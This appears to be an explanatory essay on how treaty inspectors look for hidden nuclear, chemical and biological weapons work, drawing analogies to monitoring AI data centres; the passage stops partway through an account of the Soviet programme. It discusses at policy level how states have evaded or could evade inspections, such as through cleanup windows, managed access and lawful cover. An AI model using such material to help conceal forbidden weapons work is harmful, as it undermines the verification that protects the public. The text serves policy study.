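# Verifying that states do no forbidden weapons work in hidden facilities

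## What the treaties forbid and what can be hidden

Verification, in arms control, means checking whether the members of a treaty keep it. Sometimes inspectors can do this by counting the missiles at known bases and comparing the total with the owner's list. It is much harder when a treaty bans something that a state could do in a small, ordinary-looking or underground building, because somebody has to find the building before anyone can inspect it. In *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), the US National Academies described knowing where to look as the main problem with hidden stocks of nuclear weapons and material.

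Most experience with this problem comes from three treaties, which cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Researchers now study these treaties for guidance on artificial intelligence (AI), whose development no treaty limits. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) found that international coordination on AI had not gone beyond defining risks and setting voluntary standards.

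### What each treaty bans, and who checks

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) treats its members unequally. A state that had built and exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, and it promises not to give such weapons to others or help them get any. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Those members also accept safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself. As Wasil and colleagues explain, its board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

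Article IV of the same treaty protects an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty therefore bans the bomb but permits much of the work that leads to one. Many governments read the right as covering uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Modest enrichment produces reactor fuel, and the same process taken much further produces bomb material.

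The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes no exception for the great powers. Under Article I, members may never develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any weapons and weapons plants they own. Chlorine and phosgene, which armies used in the First World War, are also ordinary industrial chemicals, so Article II defines chemical weapons by purpose and quantity. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in a type and amount that fit that purpose.

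The OPCW also checks compliance by collecting members' declarations and sending inspectors. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice and at any site, declared or not. The inspected state has no right to refuse, according to the OPCW's summary of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, applies a similar purpose test. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful use. The ban also covers weapons to deliver them. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, but the convention has no inspectorate.

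The chemical and biological weapons bans depend on what the work is for, so the same vessel can be used lawfully to make a pesticide and unlawfully to make a nerve agent. Such equipment is called dual-use because it can serve both permitted civilian work and forbidden or military work. It makes lawful cover possible, meaning a permitted activity that innocently explains equipment, purchases or staff that forbidden work also needs. Lawful cover becomes easier to find as civilian industry grows. In 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Technical Aspects of Biological Weapon Proliferation*, thought the world's biotechnology industry was still young enough that forbidden work had little lawful activity to blend into. A few years later Jonathan Tucker, in *Verification Provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described plants capable of both kinds of work as ubiquitous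 in a fast-growing global industry.

### Diversion, misuse and undeclared facilities

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) separates three problems that require different evidence, though people often conflate them when arguing about whether cheating can be detected. In a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in peaceful use there, the agency aims to detect the diversion of declared material from declared sites, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country.

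Inspectors check for diversion by measuring the material a site holds and comparing it with the records. Under the standard agreement, material counts as diverted if it goes to weapons or to "purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to find out what became of missing material or prove that it went into a bomb, as an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* explains. Measurements and records never match exactly, even when the owner is honest. The US government's estimate of all the plutonium it ever made or acquired exceeds what it can account for by 2.8 tons, about 2.5 percent of production, because of errors in measurement, records and estimates. The National Academies nonetheless judged that IAEA-style safeguards should detect any significant diversion from declared stocks and plants.

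Misuse is forbidden work inside a site that inspectors already visit. The IAEA's example is an operator using a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium without reporting it. All the declared fuel may still be accounted for, so inspectors cannot rule out misuse by checking fuel records alone and must also establish how the reactor has been used.

An undeclared facility is a site that a treaty requires a state to report but that the state has not reported. Inspectors therefore have no records to audit and no known plant to watch. A state can keep a building secret without breaking any rule if it has no obligation to report it. Before 1992, the standard IAEA arrangements required preliminary design information on a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material entered it. That year the agency's board approved a revised rule that requires this information as soon as the state decides to build.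 Keeping a half-finished plant secret could therefore violate the new rule even if the old one allowed it.

These distinctions also apply to AI. If an agreement required states to report large data centres, a state could move chips out of a declared data centre, train a forbidden AI model inside one, or build another and never report it. By counting the chips in declared data centres, inspectors could detect that some had been removed, but not what the remaining chips were computing. The count could not by itself reveal an unreported data centre.

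Each of these violations can be discovered too late for the discovery to help. The formal objective of nuclear safeguards is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection, as quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Detection is timely if it leaves others time to act before the violator has what it wants. A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed for a first weapon, which the IAEA puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The deterrence objective makes the system's record hard to interpret, since safeguards that deterred every would-be violator would never catch one.

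### What an outsider can see

Besides relying on inspectors, governments use their own satellites, sensors and signals interception, known as national technical means, to monitor other states without entering their territory. How much these detect depends on what the building and its supply lines look like from outside.

The table compares four kinds of site. The figures for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, come from the National Academies and describe a plant able to make ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium a year. The chemical and biological rows follow Tucker, except for power and staff. He gives no figures for those, so the entries are inferred from lawful plants that use similar equipment. The data centre entries are order-of-magnitude estimates.

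| Site | Size | Power | Special inputs | Staff | Lawful twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge enrichment plant | About 10,000 square metres of floor | About 300 kilowatts, like many large commercial buildings | Tens of tons of natural uranium a year; thousands of centrifuges | At least several hundred people across the whole weapons programme | Enrichment plant for reactor fuel |
| Nerve-agent plant | Fairly large industrial site | Probably that of an ordinary chemical works | A limited set of precursor chemicals, in bulk | Probably an ordinary industrial workforce | Pesticide plant |
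| Biological-agent plant | Possibly a small warehouse | Probably unremarkable | None that lawful makers do not also buy | Probably few | Vaccine plant |
| Large AI data centre | Very large building or campus | Tens to hundreds of megawatts | Advanced AI chips in the tens of thousands or more; heavy cooling and grid equipment | Many builders, then a small operating crew | Commercial data centre, physically the same |

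The quantities needed explain much of the gap between the chemical and biological rows. Tucker puts a militarily significant stock of chemical agent at 80 to 1,000 tons, and a biological one at kilograms to tens of kilograms. Nuclear work is harder to hide than the weight of its product suggests. A bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium also weighs only kilograms, but making it takes tons of natural uranium. The National Academies note that satellites can easily identify mines and mills, and that intercepted signals can reveal attempts to import uranium in secret.

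The data centre differs from everything else in the table in how much power it needs. Nvidia rates the server version of its H100, a chip commonly used as a yardstick for AI computing, at up to about 700 watts. The 300 kilowatts that would run the centrifuge plant would run only about 430 of these chips, before any allowance for cooling. A hall with 100,000 of them would draw 70 megawatts for the chips alone, nearly all of which would leave the building as heat. This makes a large data centre more like a reactor that produces plutonium. The National Academies estimated that a reactor able to produce ten significant quantities a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, and considered such production practically impossible to hide because infrared sensors on satellites would detect the waste heat.

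A forbidden data centre is harder to identify than a plutonium reactor. The reactor has distinctive features that analysts can recognise, but the data centre's heat looks like that of the many lawful ones. A satellite image may give a fair idea of how much computing a building could hold, but it doesn't show whether the work inside is a weather forecast or a forbidden training run. Every site in the table presents some version of this problem because each has a lawful counterpart, so even after a search has found a building, someone still has to establish what goes on in it.

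### Why an empty search proves little

The more likely a search was to find a hidden site if one existed, the more reassuring it is when the search finds nothing. If *p* is the probability, before the search, that a site exists, and *d* is the chance that the search would find it, then the probability that a site exists after a fruitless search is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*), ignoring false alarms. For example, if the initial probability is 20 percent, finding nothing lowers it to about 2 percent when the search had a 90 percent chance of success, but only to about 18 percent when it had a 10 percent chance.

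*d* varies enormously with the kind of site, even when the search method is the same. The National Academies describe an IAEA study of air sampling over a million square kilometres of the Middle East. A network of 26 stations would probably detect a hidden reprocessing plant, where workers extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, anywhere in the part of that area most able to support one, because such plants release a gas that is very hard to trap. Finding nothing would therefore be good evidence against reprocessing there. The same network would cover only a tiny fraction of the area for a centrifuge plant, which might release 0.01 to 1 gram of enriched uranium a year, so finding nothing would be almost no evidence against one.

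Past successes do not provide the missing number either. The National Academies wrote in 2005 that US intelligence had learned of every known nuclear weapons programme relatively early, but that record leaves out any programme that was never discovered.

The IAEA acknowledges this limitation in its annual findings. Its most favourable finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities. The agency reaches it when a full evaluation turns up no indication of diversion, misuse or undeclared work, but says that absolute assurance is not possible. It reserves the finding for states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and wider access than ordinary safeguards so that it can look for undeclared nuclear work. The protocol raises *d*, which makes finding nothing stronger evidence. *Safeguards strengthened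 across 190 states in 2024*, published by Nuclear Engineering International, reports that 182 states had comprehensive agreements that year and 137 of those also had the protocol in force, but the agency drew the broader conclusion for only 75. For another 61, it could vouch only for declared material because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Advocates of inspection argue that wide access, combined with intelligence, can make discovery likely enough to justify the cost and intrusion. Sceptics, thinking mainly of biological weapons, answer that some work is so small in scale and so similar to lawful work that no tolerable inspection system could verify its absence. Another group would ban or restrict the lawful activities that provide cover, so that finding the equipment would prove a violation. Others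 emphasise sanctions, arguing that even a modest chance of discovery can deter a government if the penalty is heavy and certain enough.

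## The case for inspection

To build weapons in secret, a government has to obtain material, process it, turn the product into weapons, store them, and keep everyone involved quiet for years. Supporters of inspection base their case on the number of steps this takes. In *Chemical Weapons Convention Verifiability Assessment*, Mengel, Dee and colleagues (1994) conceded that inspectors may find it extremely difficult to establish that a plant has made chemical agents. But they pointed out that a state that wants a usable arsenal must also fill munitions and stockpile them, and that it risks exposure at each step.

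Routine inspections at declared sites help expose hidden facilities. They make it hard for a state to take what it needs from its lawful industry, so a state that cheats has to set up a second, secret supply line. That gives intelligence agencies more to notice, and inspectors with wide enough access can then check what the agencies find.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well inspection has worked for nuclear agreements. The strongest inspection and monitoring systems had no known major failures, while an older IAEA system that focused on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. This record is encouraging, but only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations under the strong systems, and states with nothing to hide may be more willing to accept strong inspection.

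### How nuclear inspectors look for hidden work

The work begins with the state's own declarations and its plant operators' books. To check the books, inspectors do a sum much like a warehouse's stocktaking, in which the closing stock is what they measure at the end of the period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35. It should hold 105. If inspectors measure 104.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, and they have to decide whether measurement error could explain it. At a big plant that handles 800 kilograms a year, measuring to within 1 percent leaves an uncertainty of 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA assumes a state needs for a first bomb.

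The IAEA therefore supplements accounting records with seals and cameras. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the standard safeguards agreement written after the NPT came into force provides for both. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the inspectors' last visit, so they don't have to measure its contents again.

Inspectors also check that a plant matches its operator's description. The operator gives them drawings and capacity figures, which they check by walking through the building, preferably during construction, while they can still see the pipes. They look for equipment or connections that the declared work doesn't require, and use the layout to decide where to put cameras and take measurements.

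In the mid-1990s the IAEA added surface sampling to its inspections. An inspector wipes a surface with a small square of clean cotton cloth and seals the cloth in a bag, taking several samples from the same spot so that different laboratories can check one another's results. Work with uranium or plutonium sheds particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and ordinary cleaning seldom removes them all. A uranium particle of that size weighs a few trillionths of a gram, but a laboratory can still measure the proportions of its isotopes with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates atoms by weight.

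Analysts can infer much about the material's history from those proportions. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and the fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent. If a plant has declared that it enriches to 5 percent and a particle from its floor contains 60 percent, the operator must explain the discrepancy. Uranium-236 hardly exists in nature but forms inside reactors, so a particle that contains it probably came from uranium that had been used as fuel. With plutonium, analysts can estimate how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. They can also estimate when the plutonium was last purified, because one of its isotopes decays into americium at a known rate.

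A swipe sample is strong evidence that a certain material has been near a surface, but much weaker evidence of anything else. Analysts can't tell from a particle how much material there was, and they can't easily tell whether the particle arrived on second-hand equipment, as Iran claimed in 2003. An inspector also has to get into the building, or at least close to it, to take the sample.

Satellite images help inspectors choose which buildings to inspect. The IAEA buys the images from commercial firms and compares them with the site plans that states submit. Analysts can also check archived images to see when a building appeared or a road changed course. They use images mainly to decide what to ask about.

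Until the 1990s inspectors had little right to investigate away from declared nuclear sites. The IAEA's board adopted the model Additional Protocol in 1997, after Iraq was found to have run a secret programme partly inside a complex that inspectors were already visiting. A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more than nuclear material, including its fuel-cycle research, its manufacture of centrifuge parts and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can ask for "complementary access" to check these reports, normally at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already at the site and want to see another building there. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country. A state that can't let them in must try to satisfy them another way, such as by letting them sample nearby.

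The IAEA can do all this without accusing anyone. It can request complementary access simply to resolve a question or an inconsistency in what the state has reported, as the international lawyer Masahiko Asada explains in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). Special inspections, an older power, are more awkward because requesting one comes close to saying in public that the agency suspects the state. The agency can request one if it concludes that the state's information and routine visits are not enough for it to do its job. If the state refuses, the board can declare the access urgent and essential and take the dispute to the Security Council. North Korea refused in 1993, and the agency has hardly used special inspections since.

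#### Evaluating a whole country

IAEA analysts evaluate a state as a whole, combining its declarations and the inspectors' own results with satellite images, scientific papers and trade records. They work out the plausible routes by which that country, with its existing industry and skills, could get material for a bomb, then compare the evidence on each route. National intelligence agencies also pass on tips, which Baker treats as a main source of leads to undeclared sites.

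A hypothetical state declares a mine producing 50 tons of uranium a year, but satellite images of the waste heaps suggest an output nearer 80. Then a foreign supplier reports that a company in the same country has tried to buy a large number of vacuum pumps, which have many ordinary uses but are also needed in an enrichment plant. Neither fact proves a violation, but 30 extra tons of natural uranium a year would contain enough uranium-235 for several bombs, so the analysts ask the state to explain the difference. It may have a good answer, since estimates from waste heaps can be badly wrong. If its answer doesn't fit the rest of the evidence, inspectors can ask to visit the mine and the company's warehouse and take swipe samples there.

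Checking a state's account against outside records is the most persuasive part of the nuclear case. A state may be able to make one building look innocent, but its story must also match foreign suppliers' records and years of archived images, which it doesn't control. However, the method depends on intelligence agencies that share what they know when it suits them, and inspectors may be able to test a tip independently only by visiting the site.

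### Chemical plants and the challenge inspection

Chemical inspectors can't account for every chemical that might become a weapon, because industry makes too many in too many places. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the main ones into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin and mustard, along with precursors that have little or no peaceful use. A member may hold at most one ton of these in total, for permitted purposes such as medicine or research into protection against chemical weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene.

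Companies report what they do with the listed chemicals, and inspectors make routine visits to compare the reports with the plants. They also visit some plants that make unlisted carbon-based chemicals, because those plants may have equipment suitable for forbidden work. The OPCW's 2002 budget allotted only 32 of its 132 industry inspections to such plants, according to Robert Mathews's chapter in Thakur and Haru.

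The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) predicted that routine visits would settle most doubts about declared plants, because a government would be unlikely to waste a challenge inspection on one. Mengel and colleagues agreed that the routine system was good at checking declarations, but doubted that it could be relied on to catch a determined cheat. They reasoned that if a state kept forbidden shells at a declared depot, inspectors with equipment for examining munitions without opening them would have a chance to notice. But if the shells were at an undeclared depot, the OPCW would have no means of its own to find the site, and another member would have to name it and request a challenge inspection.

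#### From request to access

The member sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The request names the country and the site, describes the suspected violation and gives the information behind the suspicion. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Members who stay away or abstain therefore help the inspection go ahead, and Asada describes the decision as semi-automatic.

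The host learns which site the inspectors want at least 12 hours before they arrive in the country. It can then dispute the site's boundary and propose a different one. While the two sides negotiate at the host's alternative boundary, inspectors can record the vehicles that leave and take samples of air and soil in a 50-metre-wide strip outside it. The host must let them inside the originally requested boundary within 108 hours of their arrival, so it can have about five days to prepare, including the 12 hours' notice.

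Asada cites arms control experts who doubt that five days is enough time to clean up, because modern instruments can detect traces of a chemical agent in the vessel where it was made, even after extensive cleaning. Detection then depends largely on whether inspectors can reach the vessel. Managed access rules let the host state protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, removing papers, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings to enter. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered has nothing to do with the suspected violation.

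National law can narrow access further. The US Fourth Amendment protects people and companies from unreasonable searches, and the convention allows a host to take such constitutional duties into account. The convention forbids the host to use these duties to hide a breach, but Asada is unsure how well that rule would work in practice.

#### Why nobody has asked for one

When Asada wrote, more than eight years after the convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection, and no request has become public since. Mathews recalls that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four a year. Governments have had suspicions. At a conference of the members in 2003, the United States said it believed Iran had stockpiled chemical agents and named Sudan as another concern, but it did not request an inspection of either country.

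Asada offers several explanations. If inspectors find nothing, a guilty state may appear innocent, and the accuser would then find it harder to justify acting on its own. The accused may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. That would be awkward for the United States, where a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention gives members no right of refusal. The accuser may have to reveal something about its intelligence sources, or may not want to harm its other dealings with the suspected state.

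This greatly weakens the chemical case. A right of inspection that governments are unwilling to use adds little to the chance of discovery, and a government considering cheating can see that. Britain argued that members should use challenge inspections often enough to keep the threat credible. India replied that nobody should treat entering another's house as casual or routine.

There are precedents for making such visits less accusatory. Under a 1986 agreement on military activities in Europe, a state requesting an inspection had to give its reasons for doubting another's compliance. By 1994 the participants had dropped that condition, probably because requests had become routine. Asada suggests that friendly members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could start by requesting inspections of each other over technical questions. The IAEA's complementary access already works in roughly this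 way, which is a good reason to think the nuclear system is stronger than the chemical one at looking for undeclared sites.

### What persistence adds

A search that would probably fail in any one year may still succeed eventually, because a hidden site has to stay hidden for as long as the state needs it. Suppose a site has a 20 percent chance of discovery each year, and that the years are independent. Its chance of staying hidden for five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so its chance of discovery within that time is about 67 percent. Over ten years, the chance of discovery rises to about 89 percent. In general, if *d* is the annual chance of discovery, the chance of discovery within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

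The yearly chances of discovery are probably not independent, since a site that has survived one year is likelier than before to survive the next. If inspectors missed a building this year because it is underground and nobody who works there has talked, both may well still be true next year. If half of all hidden sites had a 40 percent annual chance of discovery and the other half had none, the average for the first year would still be 20 percent. After five years, though, inspectors would have found only about 46 percent of the sites, and they would never find more than half.

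The separate methods may not be independent either. Three agencies can all miss a building because they rely on similar satellite images, or all be wrong about one because they heard the same false rumour. But the odds may improve with time, as image archives grow, former employees talk, and inspectors use poor answers from one year to ask better questions the next. There is no good measurement of how these effects balance, and the 20 percent figure is only an illustration.

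The chance of detecting a hidden programme in time depends on how long the state needs to get what it wants. If it needs only two years, inspectors have a 36 percent chance of detecting the programme within that period. The same inspectors are much more likely to detect a programme in time if it needs ten years.

False alarms add up in the same way. If an honest site has a 5 percent chance each year of causing one, it has a 23 percent chance of causing at least one in five years. Each false alarm takes up inspectors' time and tries the host's patience, and if there are too many, governments may stop paying attention to real alarms.

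### A rehearsal at Menzingen

UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, also had a false alarm when it rehearsed an inspection in Switzerland on 8 March 2023. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes the exercise in detail. The organisers imagined an agreement to remove nuclear weapons from stores near the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. The inspectors had to confirm that one such store contained none. The Swiss army provided a former air-defence base near the village of Menzingen. The base measured about 600 by 400 metres and had 32 hardened bunkers. Six people played the inspectors and six played the hosts.

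The inspectors first walked around the base to compare it with the hosts' diagram. They found several structures that the diagram omitted, including a bunker that the hosts refused to open. Under the rules they could only measure its door and photograph it with an instant camera, so that a treaty commission could consider the matter later. They then went into two other bunkers, as the script required, where they opened some boxes and tapped on other containers to hear whether they were hollow.

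The inspectors needed radiation measurements for two items. In practice, the team took these on identical containers in other bunkers. Plutonium gives off neutrons, so they used a neutron detector for the first item. They recorded a background of 13 counts in 150 seconds just outside the bunker. The rules called for an alarm if the reading beside the container was more than four standard deviations above the background. For counts like these, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the count, so the threshold was 13 + 4√13, which rounds up to 28. The reading was 45, so the inspectors reported that they couldn't confirm the absence of nuclear weapons, although the container was empty and the base had no nuclear weapons.

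The neutrons had probably leaked from the bunker next door, where the organisers had placed a radioactive source as a separate test. The detector registered 4,485 counts from that source. If the inspectors had been able to move the empty container and measure the background where it had stood, they would have picked up the leak in both readings and could have allowed for it. A different test, for uranium, gave the right answer for both an empty container and one that held depleted uranium, but it came close to a false alarm for plutonium on the empty container.

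The trial also had difficulties with satellite images. The organisers approached six commercial providers for images of the base before the inspectors arrived, but only two could offer suitable times. Cloud spoiled some of the optical images. A radar satellite, which works through cloud, may have detected a vehicle moving near a building whose description the inspectors later challenged. The hosts of a real inspection wouldn't know which satellites were imaging the site, so they couldn't be sure of moving anything unseen.

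The trial provides little evidence about how often inspection would catch a cheat, because the hosts weren't trying to cheat and everybody knew in advance which base the team would visit. It was useful for the practical faults it exposed. Podvig concluded that inspectors should be able to enter any building inside the fence, instead of relying on the host's labels, and that negotiators should think carefully about how to measure the background.

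Even with these faults, the inspectors' job was much easier than searching for a hidden site. The base was fenced and had a limited number of buildings, and its satellite archive went back to 2001. With enough time and access, the inspectors could have looked everywhere. Switzerland as a whole is about 170,000 times the size of the base. Podvig similarly argues that in disarmament, inspectors could visit known nuclear stores, which have distinctive features, one by one, but would need the right to inspect virtually any facility to verify that a country had no nuclear weapons anywhere.

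Podvig also thinks that on-site inspections rarely uncover a violation directly, and that a state's unwillingness to cooperate has been the most reliable sign of one. This is partly right, but a state that has committed no violation may also refuse to cooperate. At Menzingen, the hosts refused entry to buildings that, according to the script, held sensitive equipment and could not have held nuclear weapons.

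### The objection from military secrets

Honest governments also have things to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why rival states seldom agree not to arm against each other, even though they could save a great deal of money by doing so. In their account, each side needs to see enough of the other's activities to be confident that it is complying, but an inspector who can see that much may also learn where the other side's forces are and how to defeat them. A state that fears this will refuse access even if it doesn't intend to cheat, and its rival won't trust an agreement without access. A deal is possible only if some amount of access would expose cheating without making an honest state too vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman think that often no such amount exists. Their evidence comes from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers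 between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War.

The history of nuclear treaties gives them some support. As Mayhew and colleagues describe, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but couldn't agree on the number of on-site inspections. In 1963 they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each could monitor with its own technical means. They relied on the same means to verify their first missile limits in 1972. They did not accept inspectors at each other's missile bases until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. So the access that rivals will tolerate can grow, but it can also shrink, as the last nuclear arms treaty between the two countries has expired and nothing has replaced it.

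Defenders of inspection answer that inspectors don't have to see everything, and that managed access can give them the evidence they need while protecting unrelated secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment examined a commercial version of the problem, the fear that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets from American chemical companies. It thought companies could manage the risk by preparing well and covering sensitive equipment. Inspections might add only marginally to the danger, since industrial spies already had many other ways to get secrets. The agreement imagined at Menzingen would likewise have let a state keep secret how many weapons it owned and how they worked, because inspectors would examine only objects that were supposed not to be weapons.

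Instruments can be designed to show inspectors only what they need to know. Mathews describes "blinded" equipment for chemical inspections, whose software reports only whether chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention are present. Baker thinks that inspections of AI chips would need comparable protection for the data of the chips' users.

This reply works well for secrets inside a building, but much less well when the secret is the building's location or the layout of a country's defences. Iraq's leaders feared that what inspectors learned would help the United States attack them, and covering equipment could not have removed that fear. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But each could already see much of the other's bases by satellite, so the disclosure probably did them less harm than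 it would do to a weaker state that relies on concealment for its defence.

Managed access also makes inspection less likely to find anything. Mengel and colleagues considered the restrictions on access and sampling a real limit on what a challenge inspection could establish, and a guilty host can invoke them as easily as an innocent one. The restrictions hinder detection least when a violation leaves a substance that has almost no lawful use. For example, a blinded instrument that detects sarin in a pesticide plant reveals hardly any commercial information, and the finding is very hard to explain innocently.

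## The case that hidden biological work cannot be verified

Inspectors looking for biological weapons can rarely expect evidence as clear as sarin in a pesticide plant. Anthrax bacteria can survive in soil for decades, and vaccine makers grow one strain of them, so finding the bacteria in a building proves little.

The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody the right to inspect facilities. Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991), in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, explain that neither superpower asked for international inspection during the negotiations. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons and expected a long argument over verification. The Soviet Union generally preferred states to rely on their own means of monitoring. Members can complain to the Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. The most serious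 attempt to add inspections ended in 2001, when the United States concluded that they could not work.

### What the sceptics argue

Laboratories and fermentation plants exist all over the world, and they look much alike from outside. A fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, can make a weapon as well as medicines, dairy products, alcohol or biofuel. Smithson, who believes in inspection, accepts in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) that satellite images show little of use at such sites and that telling peaceful work from military work is hardly easier from inside.

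A government also has less need to keep a stockpile that inspectors might find. Meselson and colleagues thought that some infectious agents could in theory kill or disable nearly as many people per kilogram as thermonuclear weapons. Some agents don't keep for long, so a state may prefer a factory that can start up quickly. Smithson describes a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that could make 300 tons of anthrax in ten months. The chief technician at Iraq's main weapons plant claimed that workers could switch a pesticide line to anthrax within a week, in which case an inspector who came before the switch would have seen a pesticide factory.

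How small a hidden facility can be depends on theKind of weapon the state wants. The United States once built a plant for bacterial weapons at Pine Bluff, Arkansas. Together with the plant that filled the munitions, it needed 858 workers at the start and 5 megawatts of electricity, about 17 times the power of the centrifuge plant that the National Academies described. Meselson and colleagues used this example to argue that making reliable biological weapons is a major undertaking. But they conceded that many states, and even terrorist groups, could make cruder and still very dangerous weapons with far less. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest when the state would settle for crude weapons.

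### Why the United States rejected the 2001 protocol

The convention's members began negotiating a protocol on inspections in 1995. By July 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part supported using his text as the basis for an agreement.

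On 25 July the American negotiator, Mahley, told the meeting that the United States could not support the protocol "even with changes" (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). His main reason was the number of relevant facilities. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. He argued that chemical inspectors have an easier job because only a limited number of plants make the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons, and those plants need recognisable equipment. If a state leaves one of them out of its declaration, the omission is itself suspicious. Leaving out a biological facility would mean little, because almost any such facility of some size could do weapons work.

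Under the draft, states would have declared only some of their facilities, and inspectors would have made routine visits to only some of those. Mahley called the result "twice-removed randomness". As an illustration, suppose that a state declares a fifth of its relevant sites, that inspectors visit a tenth of the declared sites each year, and that they have a four-fifths chance of recognising a weapons site once inside it. Multiplying these gives a 1.6 percent chance per year of catching a weapons site placed at random. If inspectors always recognised a weapons site, the chance would still be only 2 percent. A guilty government would try to keep its weapons site off the list, and routine visits would then have no chance of reaching it. Mahley added that most visits would go to the states with the most biological industry, which he considered the least likely to be making weapons.

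He went further and claimed that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. They could still do harm by exposing trade secrets. Even a biotechnology company's total capacity can be secret, because a competitor could use it to work out the company's market and profits. If the company used its right to withhold such information, a rival could accuse it of hiding a weapon, and it might have to reveal the secret to clear its name.

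Research on defence against biological weapons raised a similar difficulty. The United States had the largest such programme at the talks. Mahley argued that if states had to declare only part of this work, a violator could hide its own in places it did not have to report. He said that declaring all of it would put too much sensitive American research at risk.

Some of his objections had little to do with detection. Several governments wanted the protocol to end the export controls that a group of mostly richer states applied to biological equipment, and the United States refused. He also doubted the Senate would approve the text. But he thought the effects of a weapons programme, such as an outbreak of disease, would be less ambiguous than most other evidence, and he criticised other states' attempts to restrict investigations of them.

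Others in Washington still wanted the protocol. At the House hearing for which Mahley wrote *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), former ambassador James Leonard argued that completing the protocol would make the United States safer despite its clear imperfections. The government also declined to endorse further negotiations, as the Arms Control Association reported, and the talks stopped.

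Mahley's claim that inspectors would learn nothing useful had never been properly tested at American sites. A 1999 law required the government to hold practice inspections at companies, universities and its own installations. Neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration had done so, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a plan that drug and biotechnology experts drew up with CSIS, a Washington research institute. The best available evidence therefore comes from two real weapons programmes, which both sides cite.

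### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the convention's first members, was building up a new biological weapons programme when it signed. The leadership ordered the work in 1971 and two years later created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that gave the programme a lawful cover. By Smithson's account, the programme grew to about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 facilities. Many of Biopreparat's plants also made medicines and veterinary products for sale. Officials told recruits that the research was for defence against an American programme, and only those who rose further learned that it was for attack.

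Western governments had clues for decades. American analysts photographed a suspected test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, in 1957. The Soviet military was testing anthrax, plague and smallpox on animals there, but a 1965 report declined to call it a biological test site, partly because its layout didn't resemble American proving grounds and it had no sophisticated airstrip.

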